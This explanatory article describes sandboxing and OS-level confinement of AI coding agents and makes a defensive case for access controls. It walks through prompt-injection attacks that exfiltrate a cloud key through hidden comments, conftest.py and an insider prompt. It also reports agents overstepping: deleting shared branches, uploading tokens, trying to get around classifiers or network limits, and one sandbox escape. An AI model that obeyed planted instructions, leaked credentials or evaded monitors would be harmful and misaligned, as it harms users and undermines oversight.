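# Operating-system workspaces for AI agents: what they isolate and where they fall short

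## What is an agent workspace?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next action. When the actions are commands on a computer, the agent workspace is the environment where they run: the files, running programs, user account, network access and keys available to the agent while it works.

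On an ordinary laptop with no special restrictions, an agent's workspace is more or less everything the laptop's owner can access. Operating-system makers and agent developers now offer narrower workspaces, from a restricted process to a separate machine in a data centre. To understand what these workspaces restrict, the reader needs to know how a model's text becomes a running program and what the operating system checks when that happens.

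### From text to a running command

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses software developer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A tool is a program the model can request by name. One tool might edit a file, another search the web, and a third pass a command to the shell, the program that reads typed commands and starts other programs.

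The harness is ordinary software that surrounds the model, carries out its tool calls and applies permissions. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to add a feature to a large code repository, run the tests and submit the change for review. The harness puts these steps in order, validates the outputs and deals with failures. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, has such a harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes Codex CLI as a local agent that works on the user's machine.

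Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The harness assembles a list of messages: standing instructions, tool descriptions, relevant notes from earlier sessions, and the developer's request. It sends the list to the model, which often runs on a remote server, and gets text back. In Pirch and colleagues' algorithm for this loop, the harness appends the text to the list and looks for a tool call. If it finds one, it parses the tool's name and arguments, runs the tool and appends the result. The next round begins with the longer list. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches a preset number of rounds.

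For security, the most important step to watch is when the tool runs. OpenAI's *Local shell*, a guide for developers who write their own harness, explains that the model returns a shell command and the developer's code executes it. In the guide's sample code, the model's request contains the command, a set of environment variables, a time limit, a user and a working directory. The harness runs the command as a child process and collects its output; if the command fails, the harness returns the exit code as a line of text. The model only produces text, and a program that the user installed runs the commands and accesses any files. The guide warns that arbitrary shell commands can be dangerous and tells developers to sandbox them or filter them against strict lists before running them.

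### What the kernel receives

For a Python project, the command might be `pytest`, which runs the tests. The harness has the kernel, the core of the operating system, start a new process. A process is a running program together with its memory and the labels the kernel keeps for it. One label is the user account the process belongs to. A new process normally inherits this account from the process that started it, and it usually gets a copy of that process's environment variables too. Developers often store keys for online services in these named values.

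A process can compute within its own memory, but to open a file, start another program or contact another computer, it has to make a system call, a request to the kernel. When the test runner opens a test file to read it, the system call contains the file's path and the kind of access requested. The kernel checks the account the process runs under against the file's permissions. On Linux and macOS, the basic permissions set what the owner, a group and everyone else may do with the file. Windows attaches a list of accounts and the operations each may perform. The kernel returns a handle to the file if the permissions allow the access, and an error if they don't. Most desktop systems make no comparable check on outgoing network connections by default.

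If a text editor and an agent's shell command make the same request from the same account, the kernel normally allows both or denies both. A system call does not record whether a language model composed the command, which sentence in the model's input led to it, or whether the developer would have approved it.

Pirch and colleagues liken the agent's runtime to a kernel, since both stand between an untrusted party and the resources it wants. The comparison helps with the design of harnesses, but it is limited because a harness is an ordinary program running under the real kernel. Once the harness has started a shell, the shell's system calls go to the real kernel without passing through the harness again.

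A program therefore normally has all the authority of the user who started it, whatever the task. In *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop*, Alpert (2025) notes that separate user accounts on a desktop form a boundary, but in practice people do all their work under one. Some actions, such as recording the screen, require a specific permission, but a user who wants an agent to operate the computer has to grant most of these permissions. Alpert sees no good way to give an agent access to everything on the machine except the password manager, the bank, the cloud credentials file and the keys in environment variables.

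### Four ideas from before agents

The problem of running untrusted programs is much older than language models, and four ideas from earlier work on it recur in the design of agent workspaces.

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. Access controls can keep the program away from the customer's other files, but they do not stop it from passing on the data the customer gave it. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem. His list of leaks shows how hard it is:

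- The program can write the data into a file that its owner reads later, or send a message to a process its owner controls.
- It can encode a few bits in the bill for its own work.
- It can vary its load on the machine, so that a second program can recover the message from changes in performance.

Lampson's workable rule for confining a program is to also confine every untrusted program it calls. This matters for agents because an agent's shell starts a test runner, which in turn starts the project's own code. A rule forbidding the confined program to call any other program, including the operating system, would be sufficient, but Lampson dismissed it as impractical. His contribution was to treat confinement as a constraint on a program while it runs, "not an intrinsic property of a program", so it can apply to a program that nobody has vetted.

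Something has to enforce the constraint. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, considers a malicious user who has legitimate access to a shared computer and can run arbitrary programs on it. It proposes a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorized uses. Programs must not be able to tamper with the monitor, every access must go through it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system, did not meet these requirements. The hardware kept a user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large to verify. The requirements give a standard for judging whether a boundary deserves trust.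 However, Anderson aimed to limit each program to what its user may do, and an agent needs much tighter limits than that.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, sets out the principle of least privilege, under which each program and each user works with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or an error, and it leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. The tutorial also defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations. In practice the principal is usually a user account, so the kernel treats a developer and an agent who share an account as one principal. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) applies the principle of least privilege to coding agents. An agent with permission to fix a failing test should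 not also get write access to the pipeline, the automated system that builds and releases the software. The principle is hard to apply because nobody knows in advance exactly which files a repair will need.

A program can also have a permission for good reason and use it on behalf of someone who lacks it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to that directory. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write there.

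Hardy says the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the staff added the extra permission. The compiler then drew authority from both its user and its own licence, and had no way to indicate which one a given request relied on. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and authorizes its use. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a token for the destination file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no token for it. The story shows that someone without authority can borrow it from a program that has it, without breaking into anything.

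*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies the story to coding agents, which take direction from both the person who installed them and whatever remote file or tool description they last retrieved. The agent's case is similar but worse, because retrieved text can give an agent a whole new job, while Hardy's user could only give a file name to a program whose job was fixed.

### Prompt injection

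Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It may arrive in a file, a web page, an email, a tool's description, or a prompt that the user copies without reading it closely.

This is possible because standing instructions, the developer's request and the contents of every file the agent reads all enter the same message list as text, and the model picks its next action based on the whole list. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents, including OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines, and found that all four put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context. They class this as a violation of process isolation, the principle that one program should not be able to access another's memory. They left out coding agents, which they consider more tightly controlled, but a coding agent also has to read a repository's files into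 its context.

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical attack on a coding agent that has shell access, keys in its environment variables and a network connection. An attacker places suggested shell commands in a README, the introductory file of a repository, and the agent runs them as part of its analysis. The commands inherit the keys from the environment and send them to the attacker in outgoing requests. The attack doesn't depend on a software flaw. The paper calls the underlying condition ambient authority, meaning that every command gets the keys because it runs in that environment, whether or not its task requires them.

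### Two things called a workspace

Developers use "workspace" in two senses. In code editors and many coding agents, it means the project folder the user gives the agent to work on. More broadly, it means the whole contained environment, as in Windows' agent workspace feature, which gives an agent a separate account and desktop. A claim that an agent "cannot leave the workspace" may therefore mean only that its file-editing tool refuses paths outside the project folder, while its shell commands can still read the rest of the home directory.

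The agent workspace in the wider sense has six parts. The last column shows what each part contains when a coding agent fixes a test on a developer's laptop with no sandbox.

| Part | What it covers | On the developer's laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The project folder and every other file the agent's processes can open | The source code, and the rest of the home directory |
| Processes | The agent's commands and everything those commands start | The shell, the test runner, the project's own code |
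| Account and desktop | The principal the processes run under, and the windows, clipboard and screen they can use | The developer's own account and desktop |
| Network | The addresses and services the processes can contact | The site that supplies software packages, and any other site |
| Credentials | Passwords, keys and tokens the processes can read or use | A cloud key in the home directory |
| Stored state | Whatever outlasts the session | Saved conversations, agent memory, scripts that run later |

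Stored state is the easiest part of a workspace to overlook. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* lists Git hooks among the places where an attack can persist. These are scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically at events such as saving a change. An attack can also persist in an agent's long-term memory. Lampson's first rule was that a confined program must keep nothing from one call to the next, but developers now build agents to retain information because an agent that remembers a project is more useful.

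### A failing test in a cloned repository

A developer clones a public repository onto a laptop and finds that one of its tests fails. The developer starts a coding agent in the project folder and asks it to fix the test. The agent's commands run without a sandbox or an approval prompt. The harness runs under the developer's own account, and `~/.aws/credentials` in the home directory holds a key to the company's cloud servers.

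One of the repository's contributors is an attacker, who has added a hidden comment to the file that explains how to run the tests. A web browser doesn't display the comment, but any program that opens the raw file can read it. In the comment, the attacker tells the reader to fetch the cloud key and upload it to a certain web address before running the tests, supposedly to configure the test environment.

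The agent opens the file, and the harness adds the contents to the message list. The model may ignore the comment or point it out to the developer. If it follows the comment, it returns a shell command that reads the key and sends it to a web server, and the harness runs the command. The kernel allows the command to read the key file, which the developer's account owns, and to connect to the server, so the attacker needs no account on the laptop and no bug in any program on it.

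The agent may then repair the test, leaving the developer with working code and no sign of trouble. Lampson pointed out that a program that leaks data generally leaves no evidence of it, unlike a program that does its job badly, which produces incorrect output.

The key is outside the project folder, so confining all the agent's commands to that folder would have protected it. The other powers in the example are harder to take away, because the agent has to run code from the repository to find out whether the test passes, and it may need the network to install a missing package.

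## Why put the security boundary around the agent instead of in the model?

The developer in the last example loses the cloud key because the model follows the hidden comment and the workspace gives the resulting command access to the key. Preventing either would have protected the key.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) advises developers to begin with the workspace. It divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Better training has lowered the likelihood, but the possible damage, or blast radius, grows as developers give agents more access and as models become more capable.

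The case for securing the workspace first rests on three claims. Defences in the model sometimes fail. People who approve an agent's actions one by one stop catching the dangerous ones. An access check allows or blocks the same actions whatever the agent or its user intended. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and most of it comes from Anthropic's tests of its own products.

### How often model-level defences fail

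A model-level defence changes what the agent is likely to do. Developers train the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, and they add classifiers, other models that label a text or a proposed action as safe or dangerous. Neither is guaranteed to work, so developers measure how often each fails.

The security firm Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark measures how often prompt injection takes control of an agent. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts, and 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt them. If each attempt independently had a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.001)^100, or about 9.5%.

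The measured figure is lower, as it is for other Claude models. The table compares the formula with rates from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the technology news site VentureBeat, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models.

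| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The gap for Opus 4.7 could come from rounding, since 0.1% is an approximate figure, but the gap for Opus 4.5 is far too large for that. A more likely reason is that a benchmark averages over easy and hard scenarios. Suppose an attack always works in 5% of scenarios and never works in the rest. The attacker's success rate is then 5% after one attempt and still 5% after a hundred, when the formula predicts 99%.

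Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. An attacker who sees why one attempt failed can write a better one. A text that works against one copy of a model will probably work against many others, because every copy has the same weights, the numbers that training produces. But if a planted text reaches 1,000 agents and each has a 0.2% chance of following it, about two will follow it on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent.

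Newer models resist injection much better, although the figures are hard to compare over time. Anthropic has dropped the benchmark behind the Opus 4.7 figures because Claude models had nearly saturated it, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. On the replacement, which has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. Schneier on Security gives 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

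How well a model resists attacks also depends on what the agent is operating. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in the coding test that VentureBeat describes. In the graphical interface, attackers with 200 attempts succeeded 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards on.

Two recent tests found no successful attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, the safety report published with the model, gives a success rate of 3.70% for browser attacks without the additional safeguards.

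Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the second result. In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, and only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 5.83% in Auto-review, a permission mode of OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

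These zeros are the best evidence against the claim that model-level defences will always let some attacks through, but they don't refute it. The Trajectory Labs test used attacks optimized against Opus 4.7 and didn't adapt them to the models under test, though a determined attacker would. Ten repeats of 72 scenarios are also less informative than 720 different attacks. There is little public evidence on persistent attackers. When VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents from this spring, only Anthropic's showed how success rates rise with repeated attempts. The Decoder reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

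### When nobody is attacking

Agents also do damage without an attacker. Anthropic calls an action overeager when the agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by using a key it happened to find. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier let through 17% of such actions. If an agent attempts ten of them and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 84% (1 − 0.83^10).

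The misses are probably not independent. In most of the cases Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but mistook something the user said for permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not told it to overwrite the shared repository's history. The user's remark stays in the session's record, so the classifier may misread it again when it judges the next action. The misses would then be concentrated in fewer sessions, with several in each, although the average would still be 1.7 in ten attempts.

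The 17% is a rough estimate because Anthropic based it on only 52 real actions. About nine of those were misses, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Anthropic could have chosen a stricter setting. The classifier has a fast first stage that misses only 6.6% of overeager actions but blocks 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first stage flags, which cuts the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raises the share of overeager actions missed to 17%. Each wrongly blocked action makes the agent retry, and the retries add up over a long task.

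The miss rate varies widely with the test. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, the miss rate was 12%, and it fell to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports secondhand that an outside test found a miss rate of 81%. The testers used requests of varying vagueness about jobs such as deleting branches and restarting services, and a Claude model labelled the results with some human checking. Only 160 of the 253 actions reached the classifier, partly because auto mode lets an agent edit files in the project folder without a classifier check. The 81% figure deserves little weight until the underlying study is easier to examine, but it fits Anthropic's finding that the classifier has trouble identifying what a user has authorized.

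### What an approval rate can show

The alternative to a classifier is to ask the user. Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked the user to approve file writes, shell commands and network use. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests and concluded that people pay less attention to each one as they accumulate.

The 93% alone doesn't support this conclusion. If one request in a hundred were dangerous, a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve 99% of them. We need to know which requests reviewers approved to tell whether they are paying attention.

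Anthropic later tested this by hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the test software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier requests.

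The testers had none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than a developer at work. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people at different points in a session, and those who reached their fiftieth request may have been clicking faster from the start. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published when it made auto mode the default. Even so, the refusal rate was only 13.6%, so real developers could refuse dangerous commands several times as often and still approve most of them.

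Newer usage data from Anthropic show that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work. Users evidently do push back on some questions, although plans may also deserve rejection more often than single commands do. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts off.

These are reasons not to rely on human approval, but they aren't reasons to prefer containment, since the best supervisor in Anthropic's comparison was another model. Anthropic still tells users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, because a classifier cannot eliminate the risk.

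### Checks that ignore intent

In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher tested the company's staff by emailing an employee a ready-made prompt and asking them to run it. The employee launched Claude Code with the prompt. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read `~/.aws/credentials`, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Anthropic reports that Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs of this prompt.

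The target is the same file as in the cloned repository, but here the instruction came from the user. A defence that compares the agent's actions with the user's request therefore detects no mismatch. Anthropic's authors think a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same thing.

Access rules, by contrast, don't depend on the prompt or the model's reasons, so the result is the same for a deceived employee, a hijacked agent and a model that made a mistake. If the sandbox lets the agent's commands open only the project folder within the home directory, a command that tries to read the key gets an error from the kernel. If the agent obtained the key some other way, an egress control, which limits the outside addresses a program may contact, could still stop it from sending the key.

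The exercise shows that this attack is possible, but not how often it succeeds. All 25 runs used the same prompt, which an insider wrote and which had already fooled someone. Anthropic doesn't name the model. It also reports no runs with file and network limits in place, so the claim that those limits would have stopped the theft is an inference from how they work.

Anthropic also concluded that the model layer could not have helped because there was nothing unusual for it to notice, but that now looks too strong. By August 2026, auto mode had a category of hard denials that covers sending code or secrets to outside parties. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve these actions, even at the user's request. This protection still depends on a model recognizing the theft. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of auto mode on 1,000 synthetic thefts, many of them disguised, it missed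 5.7%.

An access rule has an advantage over relying on the model only if programs cannot bypass it. *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, by Wiesen, describes an early OpenAI design that set environment variables to send network traffic to a dead address. Git and other common tools would follow the variables, but a program could ignore them and open its own connection. Wiesen expected many well-meant programs to do this, as well as malicious ones, and OpenAI moved to firewall rules.

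Written instructions to the agent are weaker still. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested a 278-word rules file of the kind developers put in a repository for agents to read. Three coding agents ran with their permission prompts off and could send forbidden requests to a mock service. In some runs, a gate, which was a filter with no model in it, checked requests before they reached the service. The agents attempted forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps behind the gate, two of them with the rules file present, and the gate blocked all 11 requests. Without the gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs.

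Agents sometimes made forbidden requests even though nobody was attacking from outside during the test, although some of the repositories contained planted instructions. That is more useful to know than that a filter blocks the requests its author built it to block, which is expected. The study is small, and because of an error in the run script, the rules file was never tested without the gate, so Dhuri could not tell whether the file made agents more careful.

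### Treating the agent as the adversary

A threat model states who or what might cause harm, what they can do, and what the system should protect. Anthropic names three sources of risk: users, the model and outside attackers. A user may direct the agent to do harm, either maliciously or by running a destructive command they don't understand. The model may take a harmful action that nobody requested. An attacker may reach the agent through a file, a tool or the network, using prompt injection or a conventional attack on the software around the model.

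There are already recorded cases of harm caused by the model itself. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared repository, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic also found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of Opus 5's monitored outputs. In one case, an early version tried to search the web from inside a sandbox, using a method similar to one that had worked for an earlier Claude model in some training environments. The request failed because this sandbox didn't have the same weakness.

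This source of risk remains as models improve. They make fewer mistakes, but they also get better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, including routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) therefore treats the agent itself as the adversary. SideKernel is an open-source sandbox that runs coding agents on a Mac inside a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Its threat model assumes that the agent has full privileges inside the sandbox and has turned hostile, for whatever reason. Prasakis isn't predicting that most agents will turn hostile, but the assumption lets the designer decide what an agent can reach without first working out why it misbehaves.

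SideKernel has two boundaries, which Prasakis calls the south boundary (towards the host, the user's computer) and the north boundary (towards the network). The mounted folder in the table is the one SideKernel makes available inside the microVM.

| | Host side (south) | Network side (north) |
|---|---|---|
| What lies beyond it | The user's own computer | The internet and all other machines |
| What it protects | The host's running programs and its files outside the mounted folder | Data in the sandbox from theft, and outsiders from attacks launched by the agent |
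| Direction of the threat | From the sandbox to the host | Both ways |
| What SideKernel leaves open | The agent can read, change or destroy the mounted folder, and network ports it opens become available on the host | Claude's own service when the network block is on, and everything when it is off |

In the cloned repository example, the cloud key would stay outside the microVM, protected by the host-side boundary. The source code has to be inside the microVM, so only the network-side boundary could stop the agent from sending it to a stranger. If the network is open, the agent can still leak everything the user gave it, even when the host-side boundary is strong. Neither boundary prevents the agent from deleting the project.

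SideKernel's network controls are weaker. Users can block almost all traffic or none, but they cannot yet allow only approved sites. A developer whose agent needs to download one missing package has to give the agent access to the whole network. A list of approved sites would help, although an approved site could still receive stolen data.

### What has to work

The trusted computing base is all the code that must work correctly for a boundary to hold. On the laptop with no sandbox, the key is safe from planted instructions only if the model ignores them, a classifier blocks the resulting command, or the user notices and refuses it.

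The software around the model may add little protection. In all four agents Pirch and colleagues examined, the code that controls file access runs at the same privilege level as the code that processes input. A kernel, by contrast, doesn't share its privileges with the programs it checks. Security guidance in the agents' text files works only if the model follows it.

With a sandbox, keeping the key secret depends on the kernel or the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), the rules about folders and addresses, any proxy that checks traffic, and possibly part of the harness. It no longer depends on the model, the classifier or the user's attention. The kernel was already essential, so the new items are mainly the rules and the code that applies them. People can read and test these, so they come closer to Anderson's standard for a reference monitor than a large neural network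 does.

The new arrangement also has weak points. Anthropic found that established hypervisors and system-call filters held up in its products, while its own custom proxy failed. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. A persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get that process to run a command outside the sandbox, and then keeping the key secret depends on the model and the user again.

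People also make mistakes when they set up the environment. For example, Dhuri's test harness left four companies' API keys in every agent's environment variables, and one agent printed them all. A capable agent can also find flaws in the boundary. Prasakis cites the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents exploited a chain of vulnerabilities, escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An access check doesn't vary with the wording of a prompt, but errors in its code or rules can still let an agent through.

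### Permitted and wanted

The main objection to relying on access rules is that the same permission can allow both actions the user wants and actions they don't. An agent needs permission to edit the project to repair a failing test, but it could use that permission to delete the test instead, and the kernel would allow every system call involved.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, develop this objection. They point out that an instruction to delete a certain file may be routine cleanup or an attack, depending on who gave it and for what purpose. In their framework an action is secure only if it meets four conditions:

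- The agent is pursuing an objective that the user authorized.
- The action serves that objective.
- The instruction behind it came from an authenticated source.
- The resulting flow of information respects permission boundaries.

File and network rules mostly address the last condition. Siu and colleagues argue that even a sophisticated defence cannot reliably separate attacks from legitimate work if it leaves out any of the four. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) reports an example of this problem in which a user told the agent to run a deployment tool, auto mode allowed the command, and the tool also overwrote the project's source code.

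The objection is correct about access rules, but it doesn't offer a replacement for them. To check all four conditions, a system would need to determine which part of the input led to an action and whether the action served the user's goal. Siu and colleagues represent this information with oracle functions, which define what a perfect check would need but don't provide a way to obtain it. In practice, the information has to come from inferences about a neural network's behaviour, which will sometimes be wrong. Better judgement about context would therefore complement access rules, but it would also miss some cases.

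Anthropic keeps training and classifiers as a second layer behind the environment. OpenAI also works at both levels. Codex has an operating-system sandbox and an Auto-review mode, and OpenAI tests its models for resistance to known injection attacks. In the Trajectory Labs test, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a large reduction even though Auto-review is not a hard boundary.

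A security boundary around the agent therefore protects against only certain outcomes. A developer can set up the workspace so that a secret outside it stays safe even if the model, the classifier and the user all fail. The developer can also restrict what the agent may do inside, for example by giving it a read-only database connection, though this makes some tasks impossible. For everything the agent is still allowed to do, the user depends on the model's judgement and on whatever review takes place.

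Containment can increase that dependence. Anthropic says that sandboxing Claude Code's commands reduced permission prompts by 84%, and that a tight perimeter lets developers leave the agent unattended. The agent then takes more actions that no person has reviewed, any of which can damage the project folder it was given.

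## How does an operating system confine an agent's commands?

A developer who wants to protect the cloud key might start with a filter in the harness. The harness receives every command before it runs, so it could refuse commands that mention `~/.aws` or call `curl`, a common program for sending data to web addresses.

The filter would miss a lot, because the text of a command doesn't show what its processes will do. Suppose the filter allows `pytest`. When pytest starts, it runs the Python code in the project's `conftest.py` file, if there is one. The attacker can put code there that reads the key and opens a network connection, and the filter would still check only the harmless word `pytest`. This attack works even if the model ignores every hidden comment, because the agent only has to run the tests, as the developer asked.

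*Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, recommends putting the limits in the operating system because attackers often get around a harness's filter by using a permitted tool to reach a forbidden one. Operating-system limits apply to every process, whichever program started it.

A process sandbox restricts programs that run on the user's own kernel. The harness has the kernel restrict a new process before the agent's command runs in it, and every process the command starts inherits the restrictions. OpenAI's *Sandbox* says Git, package managers and test runners get the same limits as the Codex command that launched them.

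### What the limits should cover

NVIDIA considers three controls mandatory against prompt injection:

- **Network:** Commands may connect only to known-good places. Otherwise an attacker can receive stolen data or open a remote shell on the machine.
- **Writes outside the project folder:** The operating system refuses them. A file such as `~/.zshrc` runs automatically when the user opens a terminal, so an agent that can edit it can run code later with no sandbox. A changed `~/.gitconfig` can redirect data to an attacker's server.
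- **Writes to configuration files, wherever they are:** This includes files inside the project folder that define hooks or give an agent standing instructions. Hooks often run outside the sandbox, and a poisoned one in a repository can affect everyone who clones it.

NVIDIA's team would require users to change an agent's configuration by editing the file by hand, not by approving the change through a prompt. For other actions, the team proposes a company-wide list of forbidden paths that no user can override, free reading and writing in the project folder, a few named exceptions such as a specific SSH key, and case-by-case approval for everything else.

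NVIDIA recommends but does not require a second group of controls, including blocking reads outside the project folder, keeping secrets out of the agent's environment, sandboxing the whole code editor, and running the agent in a virtual machine with a separate kernel. It also wants a fresh approval for each exception, because an attacker can reuse a permission the user granted once for something harmless.

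Blocking reads isn't mandatory, even though the attack on the developer begins by reading a key. If the network is closed, a command that has read the key has no direct way to send it to the attacker, but the protection then depends on the network rule alone. Anthropic argues that file and network limits are both needed. An agent with open network access can send away SSH keys, and an agent that can alter system files may be able to restore its own network access.

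### Linux

Linux has three kernel features that developers combine in different ways. The first is the namespace, which gives a group of processes its own version of something that processes normally share, such as the file tree or the network connections. Bubblewrap, an open-source program that both Codex and Claude Code use, starts a command inside new namespaces:

1. It creates a user namespace, where an ordinary user has administrator powers that count only inside the namespace. Bubblewrap needs these powers to rearrange the file tree.
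2. It creates a mount namespace and builds a new file tree there. A bind mount makes a directory on the real disk appear at a chosen place in the new tree, either writable or read-only.
3. If the command should have no network, it creates a network namespace with no connection to the outside.
4. It starts the command, and any process the command starts stays in the same namespaces.

The order of the mounts matters because a later mount can cover part of an earlier one. *Codex CLI Split Permissions*, an independent guide (Vaughan, 2026), gives the example of a repository whose secrets folder contains a folder of public keys. Codex first mounts `/repo` as writable, then hides `/repo/secrets` by mounting an empty device over it, and finally mounts `/repo/secrets/public-keys` as read-only. The agent's command can change the source code and read the public keys, but the rest of the secrets folder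 is missing from its file tree.

This method's weakness is its reliance on user namespaces. Some Linux distributions restrict them because programs have used them to reach bugs in parts of the kernel that ordinary users could not otherwise access. OpenAI gives users a command that turns this restriction off so that Codex's sandbox can start. The setting applies to the whole machine, so the user loses this protection against every program in order to sandbox the agent.

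Products differ in what they do when the namespaces aren't available. GitLab, a company that hosts code repositories, runs agents inside Anthropic's open-source sandbox runtime. If a job can't create the namespaces, GitLab by default runs the agent without the sandbox and logs a warning. Administrators can now make the job fail instead. Without that setting, an agent can finish its work normally and the owner may not realize that it ran without the sandbox's limits.

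The second feature is Landlock, which lets a process give up access that its user account has. The process gives the kernel a list of directories and what it may do in each, and the kernel refuses those kinds of file access anywhere else. A sandbox can set these limits in a new process just before the agent's command starts. The command and its child processes can add restrictions but can't remove any. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026), about an open-source sandbox built on Landlock and its macOS counterpart, notes that the limits last for the life of the process.

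Landlock is easier to deploy than bubblewrap because it needs no administrator rights, user namespace or new file tree. Its rules are less flexible, though. A rule that makes a folder writable also covers everything below it, so it is hard to protect `.git` inside a writable project. On newer kernels, Landlock can also limit connections over TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) points out that it doesn't cover UDP. Programs usually look up website names over UDP, and an attacker can hide stolen data in those lookups, so a network block needs something besides Landlock.

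The third feature, seccomp, restricts which system calls a process can make. The sandbox supplies a small filter program, and the kernel runs it at every system call to decide whether to carry out the call or return an error. The filter can examine the type of call and the numbers passed with it, but not a file path, because the call contains only the memory address where the path is stored. A seccomp filter can therefore block all internet connections, but by itself it can't allow connections to only one website or protect a particular file.

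Codex has changed how it combines the three. Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (November 2025) describes Codex using Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to block the network. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex now uses bubblewrap and seccomp, and can fall back to Landlock on machines where the stronger method doesn't work. If the user's rules are too detailed for the fallback, Codex refuses to run the command.

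### macOS

macOS has a built-in sandbox called Seatbelt. Its rules come from a profile, a text that lists operations such as writing a file or opening a connection, and the paths or addresses where each is allowed. According to Vaughan, Codex generates a profile at run time from two base policies, one for files and one for the network. It passes the profile and the command to `sandbox-exec`, a program that comes with macOS and starts the command under the profile's restrictions.

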